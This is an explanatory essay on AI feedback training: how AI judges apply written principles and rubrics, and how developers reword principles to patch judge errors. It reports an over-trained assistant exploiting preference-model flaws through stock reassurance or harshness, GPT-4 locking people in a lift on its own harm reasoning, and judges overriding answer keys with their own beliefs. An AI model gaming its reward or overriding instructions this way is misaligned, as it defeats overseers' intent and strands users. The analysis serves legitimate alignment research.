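# Rewriting principles to compensate for an incapable AI judge

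## What does an AI judge do with written principles?

AI feedback is a way of training language models in which one model grades another's answers. The grading model, or AI judge, receives one or more answers and a principle, which is a written statement of what counts as better behaviour, and returns a verdict. Many verdicts go into a numerical reward, and training shifts the second model, the trained model, towards answers that receive a higher reward. AI feedback is appealing partly because it is faster than human feedback. Collecting comparisons from people usually takes tens of thousands of judgments, and developers may have to collect them again when their aim changes, whereas with an AI judge they can edit a sentence instead.

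Because a written principle is so easy to change, developers edit it first when the verdicts are wrong, whether or not it caused the errors. Adding three lines about medicine to the principle is much easier than teaching the judge medicine. A patch is an edit that developers make because of how the judge behaves, while their own intention stays the same.

### From principle to reward

The procedure goes back to a method that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harmfulness. They replaced the labels with 16 written principles, which they say they chose in an ad hoc way for research, and called the list a constitution. The general term for a set of principles that states how the trained model should behave is a specification.

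Training began with critique and revision. Bai and colleagues gave a model trained only to be helpful a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model usually complied. They then asked it to point out what was harmful in its answer, and after that to rewrite the answer accordingly. They drew a principle at random for each round and ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. When they read samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful anyway.

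In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to one prompt. The judge is another model, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model. It gets a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle drawn at random from the 16, and the two answers marked A and B. One of the principles is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the basic version, the developers don't have the judge write an opinion. They read the probabilities it gives to A and B and scale them to sum to one. If A gets 0.8 after scaling, the preference label for that pair is 0.8.

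These labels train a third model, the preference model. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, define it as a model that learns to assign a numerical score to any output of another AI system. It learns to score the answer the judge favoured above the other one. Last comes reinforcement learning: the assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. (Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness; helpfulness still rested on 135,296 human comparisons.)

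So the principles affect the trained model only indirectly. During reinforcement learning, the score comes from a model that imitates the judge's verdicts, and no step after the judge's uses the text of the principles. If the judge consistently makes a mistake, that mistake becomes part of the reward.

The form of the label also matters. Bai and colleagues found that labels given as probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. A probability near one half pulls the preference model in neither direction, so an unsure judge does little damage if its probabilities reflect its doubt. When the judge reasoned step by step first, it tended to give one answer nearly all the probability. They therefore forced its probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent, because otherwise the assistant learned more extreme responses. With too much training against the preference model, the assistant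 also began telling people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", or became overly harsh. Rewording the principles was one of the remedies they tried.

A verdict depends partly on the written principle and partly on the judge. Kundu and colleagues tested an extreme case, a constitution that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". It worked well with their largest models, but they consider it a significant drawback that so short a text leaves important normative questions to an opaque model. The principle that refers to a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" does much the same on a smaller scale, because the judge has to supply what that person would say.

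### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one task or one kind of task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places rubrics and constitutions on a single scale, with a constitution's criteria set before anyone has seen the input and a rubric's set for the input at hand. Both are used because many language tasks have no single answer that a program can check (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*).

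Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a typical design. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts a strong model, working from a reference answer, wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items. Each item carried a label that the researchers turned into a weight: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls that the answer should avoid. The trained model, a small one with seven billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a judge graded them. In one variant the judge marks every item as met (c = 1) or unmet (c = 0), and the reward r is the weighted share of items met:

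r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional item, and an answer meets only the essential and optional items. It earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. If the judge wrongly passes the important item as well, the reward rises to 1.0, and the training algorithm cannot detect the error. In the other variant, the judge sees the whole rubric, decides how to weigh the items, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This variant did better overall in the experiments, though it is harder to inspect.

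Later work mostly keeps the idea and changes how the score is calculated. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria passed. *EvoRubrics* (2026) adds negative weights for undesirable properties. Rubric methods differ from the 2022 Constitutional AI procedure mostly in how they produce the reward. In Constitutional AI, the judge used a principle to compare two answers, and a preference model then generalised from those comparisons. With a rubric, the judge usually grades each answer by itself, and the score can serve directly as the reward.

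Checklists are less objective than they look, because a model still decides whether each item is met. Rubric rewards are interpretable, but *Autorubric* (2026) notes that no program can verify them deterministically. In that paper's training run, which used 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each, the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts stayed unresolved. This could be because the trained model lacked the facts or because the reward taught them poorly, and the run does not distinguish between these explanations.

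Both approaches are in use in 2026. According to Shan and Shao, technical reports from several developers, including the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, describe using rubric-like criteria in training. They caution that such practices are often only partly documented. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

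### Two errors, and how they cancel

When a verdict is wrong, the fault can lie in the principles the developers wrote or in how the judge used them. Three verdicts on the same case distinguish these errors. H is the verdict the developers intended. R is the verdict a competent reader would reach, where a competent reader is an informed, careful person who applies the text as written. J is the verdict the judge gave. A text error occurs when R ≠ H, and a judge error occurs when J ≠ R.

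One recurring example uses the principle "prefer the answer that is accurate about medical risk". A user asks how much of a medicine to take. Answer A gives the right dose, and answer B gives ten times as much, in equally tidy prose and a slightly more assured tone. The people who wrote the principle want A (H = A). A competent reader, who knows the safe dose or looks it up, also picks A (R = A) without needing further wording in the principle. The judge cannot identify the safe dose, so it detects nothing wrong with B and picks it for its more assured tone (J = B). This is a judge error, not a text error. If the judge gives B a probability of 0.7, that number goes into the preference data as a label like any other.

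The diagnosis depends on how much the competent reader is assumed to know, which is debatable. Gunjal and colleagues want graders to be able to assess each rubric item without outside context or domain knowledge. By that standard, an item that leaves the grader to supply the safe dose is badly written, and the same failure would count against the text. This seems a fair demand for a rubric tied to one question. But a specification that covers every medical question anyone may ask can hardly meet it, because it would have to contain all the relevant pharmacology, so it is sensible to assume that a specification's reader is informed.

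Others have drawn a similar distinction. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats the construction of rubrics and their faithful execution as separate questions of reliability. The closest parallel is a legal one, in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* by He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), which distinguishes ambiguity that arises in writing a rule from ambiguity that arises in applying it. In one of its examples, GPT-4 controls a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. After hearing that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 shuts the doors on a couple who want to go to the lobby. Careful readers could disagree about whether the model misapplied the law or whether the clause about inaction permits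 locking people in, and where they disagree there is no single R. It seems right to attribute such cases to the text, because a more capable judge would not settle them. However, the paper is concerned with whether reasonable interpreters agree with one another and does not consider H, even though a whole panel can agree on a reading that the rule's writers never intended.

The two errors can cancel. Suppose a judge is biased towards long answers, and the principle asks for the answer that covers the question without padding. The judge keeps choosing padded answers, which is judge error. The developers change the principle to "prefer the shorter answer". This isn't quite what they mean, but it roughly offsets the judge's bias, and the padded answers stop winning. Now the judge compares a full answer of four sentences with a one-line answer that omits what the user asked for. The developers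 still want the full answer to win. A competent reader who takes the new principle literally picks the one-line answer, so the rewrite has moved R away from H. The judge, still biased towards length, picks the full answer, so J ≠ R but J = H.

With only two answers to choose from, this happens every time both errors fall on the same case: if the text points to the wrong answer and the judge departs from the text, only the right answer is left. The share of visibly wrong verdicts is therefore the share with a text error, plus the share with a judge error, minus twice the share with both. Say that out of 100 comparisons the text is wrong on 10 and the judge misapplies it on 15, with 8 cases in common. The developers see 10 + 15 − 16 = 9 wrong verdicts. They will reasonably think they have a judge that is 91 percent accurate, when it departs from the text in 15 cases of 100. (With scores on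 a scale, the errors may offset each other only in part.)

Accuracy tests of judges usually have this problem because they compare J with H and never establish R. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of answers, having decided in advance which answer in each pair was more helpful, honest and harmless. Larger models did better, which is good evidence that capability matters to judging. But we can't tell from such a score whether a miss came from the wording of the question or from the model, and some of the hits might be two errors that cancelled out.

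### Who else reads the specification

Cancelling errors matter more because a specification has readers other than the judge. If the judge were the only reader, any wording that produced the intended verdicts would be good enough, however odd it looked, at least until someone replaced the judge.

Developers read the principles to decide whether a behaviour is a fault. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude", and its other guidance and training are supposed to be consistent with it. The public reads it too, and Anthropic says one reason for publishing it is to let people see which of Claude's behaviours are intended. In the essay *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Abiri (2024) finds constitutional AI promising because both humans and machines can read its principles, which lets citizens scrutinise and contest them. He doubts that a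 text drafted by a private company can earn real legitimacy, but even the limited benefit he grants it depends on the words meaning what they appear to mean.

Sometimes the model is also trained on the text of the principles. In the 2022 procedure, the assistant learned only from revised answers and scores. Anthropic now describes its constitution as "written primarily for Claude" and uses it to generate data that helps the model learn and understand it. The text has grown accordingly. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts it at over 35,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), whereas the original principles were 16 short instructions. Claude also uses the constitution to rank responses, so the same document instructs the judge and describes the ideal to the model in training.

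All these readers also see any wording added to correct the judge. "Prefer the shorter answer" corrects a judge that favors longer answers, but a developer looking into a complaint about a curt, useless reply would conclude from the specification that the reply was correct.

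## Why do developers rewrite the principles when the judge fails?

A developer who notices a wrong verdict usually has one bad example to work from. Rewriting the principles takes a few minutes, while retraining or replacing the judge would take far longer. When the developer then tests the judge on the same example, the verdict is often right, because the developer wrote the new wording with that example in mind.

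OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a model that classifies content according to a developer's written policy. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, OpenAI promotes the model by saying that teams can change a policy and test it instantly, without retraining. OpenAI also concedes there that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at a given task, so developers who choose the editable judge may be giving up some accuracy for convenience. The instant test covers only the judge. To see how an edit affects a trained model, developers need new labels and another round of training.

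Developers can patch a principle by adding length, emphasis, detail or a combination of these. Take the principle "prefer the answer that is accurate about medical risk" and the judge that picked the tenfold dose. Developers can add length with sentences that restate or expand on the request, such as instructions to check the dose, check the warnings and think about what could go wrong. They can add emphasis with capitals, repetition or phrases like "above all". They can also add detail, meaning facts, definitions, examples or exceptions missing from the principle, such as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. Only the added detail gives this judge information it lacked, and that information covers only paracetamol.

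Readers can rarely tell from a finished set of principles which words were added to fix a failure. Two of the 16 principles from 2022 contain a capitalised "Do NOT", but Bai and colleagues don't record whether an earlier, less emphatic version had failed.

### Correcting the text after a bad result

Bai and colleagues report rewording their principles once, after too much training had made their assistant harsh or prone to stock reassurance. They wanted the judge to avoid choosing over-reactive or accusatory answers. Three of the 16 principles have language of this kind. Under one of them, the judge should choose the less harmful response but avoid any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". None of them mentions stock reassurance. There is little evidence that the rewording helped. Bai and colleagues say that behaviour "seemed" to improve "qualitatively", but they never measured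 the effect of the new wording separately from that of their other remedies.

It isn't clear whether the judge or the principle was at fault here. A principle that asks only for the less harmful answer gives a careful judge no reason to mark down a preachy one, so adding a line about preachiness may have brought the principle closer to what the developers wanted. The judge may also have overrated stern answers. Or neither may have been at fault, since an over-trained assistant learns to exploit flaws in the preference model, and this could happen even with a sound principle and a fairly good judge.

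The same paper contains a clearer case of text error, this time with human judges. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two answers. A canned refusal is completely harmless, so this instruction probably produced a lot of data favouring refusals, and the assistant became evasive. For their 2022 comparison tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open answer when both were similarly harmless. The workers had apparently understood the old instruction, but its criterion was wrong, so changing it was the right fix.

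In another case, the model was plainly at fault. During critique and revision, it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. Bai and colleagues addressed this by putting worked examples in the prompt.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a routine for rewriting the policies that platforms use to moderate their users' posts. Policy experts label a small set of examples according to a written policy. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using the same policy, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts can ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy's definitions and clarify the text. They repeat these steps until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI claims that this shortens the cycle of policy changes from months to hours.

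The routine has no separate step for cases where the policy was clear but the model applied it wrongly. OpenAI warns that language models may carry biases from their training and wants people to keep checking the results, but only the policy changes between rounds. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning may not help much, because its explanation of a mistake can wrongly give the policy's wording as the cause. The experts also try each new version on the same small set of examples, so the policy can come to fit those examples without becoming clearer.

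Some of the mismatches were probably errors by GPT-4. According to The Decoder's news report *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, well-trained human moderators outperformed GPT-4 in every area OpenAI tested, often by a small margin, while lightly trained moderators did about as well as the model. This suggests that the policy wasn't the whole problem, though training may have taught moderators things about the policy that nobody wrote down. The Decoder also says the edits were meant to get the model to give the same rating as the human in future cases, which is a different aim from making the policy clear.

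In its later guide, OpenAI openly advises developers to write for the model. It recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", stating the required output format near the top of the policy and again near the bottom, and aiming for 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. Some of this would improve a text for any reader. But if a developer deletes "usually" from a rule that has exceptions because the model handles the word poorly, the rule then covers the exceptions too, unless the developer spells them out or, as OpenAI suggests for ambiguous situations, sends them to a person.

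### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

He and colleagues automated the whole process. Their pipeline resembles automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for the wording that scores best, except that the score here is agreement. They adapted 56 of Anthropic's principles from comparisons between responses into requirements for a single response, so "choose the response that most supports" something became "your response must support" it. One judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, then applied each rule under 12 instructions for reading it, adapted from the ways American courts read statutes. For example, one instruction is to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another is to serve the purpose behind them. He and colleagues treat the results as the verdicts of 12 reasonable interpreters.

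They measure disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the interpreters finds that an answer complies with the rule, the disagreement D is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

D is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split six against six. A single dissenter gives 0.41.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote the five rules with the most disagreement. He and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the small model saw three exchanges that had divided the interpreters and wrote ten candidate rules per round, and the program kept the candidate with the least disagreement. In the other, the small model learned by reinforcement, with 80 percent of its reward for agreement and 20 percent for staying close to the original, character by character. For the final test they used 5,000 fresh scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These are the revisions they selected:

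| Original: the response must… | Revised: the response must… | Average D, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty and the like | not promote or condone them | 0.265, 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property rights and so on | not infringe upon them | 0.345, 0.096 |
| respect the right to freedom of thought, expression, religion and so on | not contain content that violates it | 0.317, 0.051 |
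| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413, 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337, 0.016 |

These are large drops. One dissenter in every scenario would produce an average of 0.413, and one in about every twelve scenarios would produce 0.033.

The first revision changed a rule that answers should discourage and oppose torture into a rule that they should not promote or condone it. A recipe for boiled eggs never mentions torture, so a strict reader would fail it under the original rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. Under the revised rule, both would pass it. The original wording was ambiguous for such cases, although some of the ambiguity probably came from converting a comparison between answers into a pass/fail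 rule. A judge that only has to choose which of two recipes opposes torture more can call a tie without failing either.

The revised rule is also weaker. If a user asks whether torture can ever be justified, a neutral summary of the arguments doesn't condone torture, but it doesn't oppose it either. He and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning changed here, though their discussion swaps the old and new wordings. They also had seven annotators compare the revisions with the originals, and for each of the five revisions in the table, most saw no substantial change in meaning.

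Other revisions went badly wrong. The first method turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", even though He and colleagues had explicitly instructed the small model to keep the rule's core intent. They attribute such results to tailoring to particular examples, but the score must also have contributed. Hardly any answer from ChatGPT contains a song about safety, so the verdict is "no" however one reads the rule, and agreement is nearly perfect.

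The annotators firmly rejected the song, but a narrow majority found no substantial change of meaning in a version of the privacy rule produced by the second method. That version forbids identifying any individual or group, directly or indirectly. Taken literally, it would stop an assistant from naming the author of *Hamlet*. Comparing two wordings is apparently a weak check unless someone also tries them on a few ordinary cases.

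### Does disagreement mean that the text is unclear?

OpenAI's experts look for ambiguity when GPT-4 disagrees with them, and He and colleagues look for it when interpreters disagree with one another. Both rewrite until the disagreement goes away. This is risky when the judge lacks knowledge. If 12 copies of a judge that doesn't know the medicine are shown the tenfold dose, they may all accept it. D would then be 0 even though all 12 verdicts were wrong.

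Disagreement also seems to depend heavily on the reader. In a second experiment, He and colleagues gave the rules to five models without instructions on how to read them. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. None of the five most contested rules was among the five that had most divided the single model. The paper ranks roughly the top 20 rules for each experiment, and the two lists share eight, when chance would give about seven. The overlap should be much larger if disagreement mainly measured how unclear a text is.

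The most striking case is the rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and so on. The five models disagreed about it in 94 percent of scenarios, yet it was the most stable of all 56 rules when one model applied different interpretations of it. Most likely each model is consistent in how it judges answers unrelated to equality, but the models differ from one another. A careful person could also judge that an egg recipe either passes or fails this rule, so the wording probably does need work. But the rewriting pipeline never changed it, because a single model's judgments stayed consistent.

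He and colleagues also tried leaving the rule unchanged and instructing all five models to use the same method of interpretation. For the equality rule, the best of the 12 instructions they tested cut average disagreement from 0.81 to 0.55. For a rule demanding "caution and conservative judgment", the best one cut it from 0.56 to 0.42. Some instructions slightly increased disagreement, and for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, just one of the 12 removed more disagreement than it created. These gains look smaller than those from rewriting, although the rules and interpreters were different. But this approach doesn't change the text for other people who read the rule.

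Defenders of rewriting can reply that a lot of disagreement does come from ambiguity in the text, and that people find it by applying the text to cases. He et al. note that legislators sometimes leave language open deliberately, to win votes or to allow for circumstances they cannot foresee. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes how judges specify the full meaning of a rule by applying it to a wide range of cases. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that anyone regulating the future suffers from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Anthropic seems to accept that a text cannot settle everything in advance. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the company's updated constitution formalises how it trains Claude to reason about values in situations nobody anticipated.

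Hart's second point matters most for principles. Until someone asks about a couple in a locked lift, the developers may have no intention about such a case, and if so, there is no H for the judge to miss. When the case forces them to decide and they add a sentence, they are completing the principle, however capable the judge is. This is a strong defence of rewriting when the dispute is about values or a rule's scope.

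It doesn't cover the tenfold dose case, where the developers knew what they wanted. He and colleagues concede that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the results match the rulemaker's intent. A mismatch in labels looks the same whether the developers left the principles ambiguous or the judge lacked the medical knowledge.

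## Which failures of a judge can wording not repair?

Adding a fact to a principle can help a judge that didn't know it, but may not fix other failures. Suppose the developers add the maximum adult dose of paracetamol, 4 grams a day, to their principle about medical risk. A judge that only lacked the figure can now catch an answer that recommends 40 grams. But a judge that can't work out that 1 gram every three hours makes 8 grams a day may still pass an answer that recommends it. A judge that learned a different limit in training may use that one instead. And if the developers also want answers of under 100 words, a judge that can't count words will miss a 130-word answer.

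A judge can fail because it lacks a fact, can't carry out the reasoning, overrides an instruction it understands, or can't detect the relevant feature. Adding a sentence to the principles helps a good deal with some of these failures and hardly at all with others. These failures also occur together, and most published error rates don't separate them.

### A missing fact

A judge that lacks a fact is the easiest to help, because developers can write the fact down. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, looked at 26 answers to factual questions that an existing dataset marked wrong because they didn't match its reference answers. Human annotators judged all 26 factually correct. AI judges that saw only the reference answers gave the 26 answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that also received relevant facts gave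 them average scores of 0.645 to 0.780.

This is a large difference, though 26 answers is a small sample. The low scores also came partly from judges following their instructions. A judge that rejects an answer because it isn't on the list may be applying its instructions correctly, in which case the error is in the text, because the list is incomplete. Either way, the judges needed information and did much better once they had it.

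The judges needed different information for each question, and a specification has no room for all of it. In the grader that Feng and colleagues later built, a model writes up to three Wikipedia searches for every question, and a second call condenses about 4,000 characters of the results into a short note. On fresh answers, this grader took an average of 0.082 off the score of a correct answer, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 for judges with only the references. It also used a new grading form, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement.

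A judge can also lack information about what experts look for, and that information is easier to put into a general text. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, compared a judge's grades with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.204 when the judge worked from a short prompt written by someone without financial expertise, and 0.627 when it had a structured rubric. A better short prompt might have closed some of that gap. Human graders who used the rubric reached a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert, so the rubric was probably clear enough, and most of the remaining gap between the judge and the experts was probably due to judge error.

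Developers have to know which fact is missing before they can add it, and the judge is little help in finding it. In an experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers sorted faulty answers by whether a large model could improve them unaided or only with feedback from a user. The large model then compared pairs of revisions by a smaller model, one written with the feedback and one without, in cases where the revision with feedback should have won. It chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time when it could have improved the answer unaided and 72.2 percent of the time when it needed the feedback. Its error rate more than doubled, though it still did much better than chance. Part of the gap may arise because harder questions are harder both to answer and to grade.

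If a judge lacks a fact, a model answer it writes before grading will have the same gap. Adding more judges may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three higher-tier language models grade 83 cases that a grader called Jev had got wrong with high confidence. Their median verdict repeated Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them. The models may all have lacked the same knowledge as Jev, but an unclear criterion or a wrong label would have produced the same pattern.

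### A fact the judge will not accept

Adding a fact only works if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving judges an answer key that contradicted what they had learned in training. They took 3,452 questions from four collections of factual questions and replaced each reference answer with a false one.

In a random swap, the new key was another answer of the same type from the same collection. For example, Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, replaced Gianluigi Buffon as the answer for best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a mistake that a person might make, such as Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. For each question, they generated one answer matching the original key and one matching the new key, then had thirteen judges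 grade both answers against both keys.

The judges only had to check whether an answer matched the key. A competent reader working from the Lehmann key would accept the answer "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon", whatever the reader remembered of the tournament. Lee and colleagues counted the share of verdicts that followed the key and calculated

gap = accuracy with original keys − accuracy with swapped keys

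A judge that always goes by the key has a gap of zero.

The largest gaps were on SciQ, a collection of science questions, where random swaps lowered GPT-4o's score from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. GPT-4o correctly rejected 85.5 percent of the original answers, which no longer matched the key, but accepted only 14.0 percent of the answers that did match. It apparently passed an answer only when the key and its own knowledge both supported it. If it had ignored the key and graded from memory, it would also have accepted the original answers and scored close to zero.

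Qwen-3-4B-think, a small model trained to reason before answering, made the opposite mistake and scored 58.3 percent on the same test. It accepted 92.7 percent of the answers that matched the key, but also about three quarters of the original answers, which didn't match it. A reminder to be strict might help this judge, but it would probably make GPT-4o worse.

Lee and colleagues make a good case that the judges' prior knowledge causes the failure. When they used a judge's own wrong answer as the new key, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges could do the task when the key didn't contradict what they believed. The gap was larger when the false key named a famous person than an obscure one, and it was small for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

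If a developer adds a fact to a principle, such as the paracetamol limit, a judge that never learned the limit will probably accept the figure in the text, but a judge that learned a wrong limit may keep using its own. The experiment may overstate this danger, since a judge's wrong belief about a dose would usually conflict with the text less absurdly than Joyce John II conflicts with Buffon. GPT-4o lost 8.4 to 22.0 points with plausible swaps, depending on the collection, and 27.1 to 48.7 with random swaps.

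Lee and colleagues then tried to correct GPT-4o with different prompts. One had a more direct instruction: it warned that the key might differ from the judge's own knowledge and added, "You MUST evaluate the predicted answer based ONLY on the given gold target". Another contained worked examples with swapped keys. A third asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth took the majority verdict from several rounds of such reasoning. These are the gaps, in percentage points, on SciQ and on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions:

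| Prompt for GPT-4o | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| More direct instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction was the only change that helped in every column. Across all four collections, it removed about a third of the average gap with random swaps and less than a tenth with plausible ones. Some of that improvement may have come from fixing an omission in the standard prompt, which doesn't cover obviously absurd keys. A careful person who found Bing Russell listed as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* might suspect a misprint. The direct instruction covers that case, so the 34.1 points that remain on SciQ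 are hard to attribute to the wording.

Step-by-step reasoning nearly closed the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA but made it much wider for random swaps on SciQ. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases with random swaps in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o explicitly appealed to its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked an answer that matched the reference as wrong.

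Wording affects how badly a judge overrides its instructions, but none of the prompts tested eliminated the problem. With a grading prompt from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 74.3 points, more than twice the gap with the direct instruction.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger judges are no safer, and several of their results support this. On SciQ with random swaps, the Qwen-2.5 judges lost 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. But some judges in their tables did far better. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on SciQ and at most 2.8 on any collection. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, but the version trained to reason lost 13.8.

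Reasoning alone wasn't enough. The small Qwen-3-4B-think still lost 40.0 points, only slightly fewer than the 44.3 its non-reasoning counterpart lost. Perhaps a judge needs both size and training in reasoning, though two pairs of Qwen models are weak evidence. Oddly, models trained to reason did better, but asking GPT-4o to reason made it worse on the same questions. Presumably the training teaches something that the request can't. Lee and colleagues tried their prompts only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a developer who used GPT-5 as the judge would have had almost nothing to fix.

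Judges also depart from instructions that don't contradict any fact. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) used a language model to find communication skills in job advertisements. Under one rule in the prompt, a single mention of mentoring or guiding counted only if the advertisement elaborated on it or gave other signs of communication. The model applied such fine-grained rules inconsistently even after careful refinement of the prompt. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or explain why. The model may have fallen back on the ordinary meaning of "communication", which includes mentoring.

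Repeated rewording can also fit a prompt to the examples rather than the task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) labelled 540 outputs by hand for faithfulness and adjusted the judge's prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the labelling guidelines more closely. Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek scored 0.555 on those examples but 0.350 on 108 held-out ones. Kimi, another judge, scored 0.71 on both sets, and Claude Opus 5 agreed with the human labels best. The held-out set is small enough that chance may have played a part, but the prompt tuned on DeepSeek worked better for other judges than for DeepSeek itself.

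### Reasoning the judge cannot carry out

Some verdicts take several steps of reasoning, even when the judge has all the facts and accepts them. For example, a judge has to follow a proof to find an error in it. A principle can list the steps, but the judge must still carry them out correctly.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared what rubrics and reasoning do for small judges. They used three Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a benchmark called RewardBench, where the judge must pick the better of two answers. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would give 50 percent. Each judge worked with a plain prompt, with a rubric written for that part of the benchmark, or in a "thinking" mode that generates reasoning before the verdict. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on safety and on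 reasoning tasks:

| Judge | Safety: plain | Safety: rubric | Safety: thinking | Reasoning: plain | Reasoning: rubric | Reasoning: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.8 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 71.6 | 84.5 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

On reasoning tasks, the rubric never changed accuracy by more than 2.4 points, while thinking added about 20 points for judges of every size. On safety, the rubric worked better than thinking for the two larger judges. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety grading follows a policy. Their rubrics define what a proper refusal contains and penalise refusing harmless requests, which are policy details a judge can't work out by thinking harder.

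With the rubric, the smallest judge's score on safety fell from 47.8 to 44.0 percent. Jayarao and colleagues infer that a judge needs some minimum capability to grade reliably. This seems right, but the threshold depends on the task and the kind of help the judge gets. On ordinary chat, a rubric raised the same judge's score from 64.0 to 71.0 percent. On safety, seven worked examples raised it from 47.8 to 58.0 percent. That is better than guessing, which the paper's summary suggests is the best this judge can do on safety, but it is still a poor basis for training another model.

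Stronger judges also make many errors on hard enough cases. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether an answer meets a single criterion, written or checked by people. The hard subset consists of cases on which four labelling models kept disagreeing but two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then agreed. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged across met and unmet criteria, was 84.41 percent on the easy subset and 55.97 percent on the hard one. Always giving the same verdict would score 50 percent.

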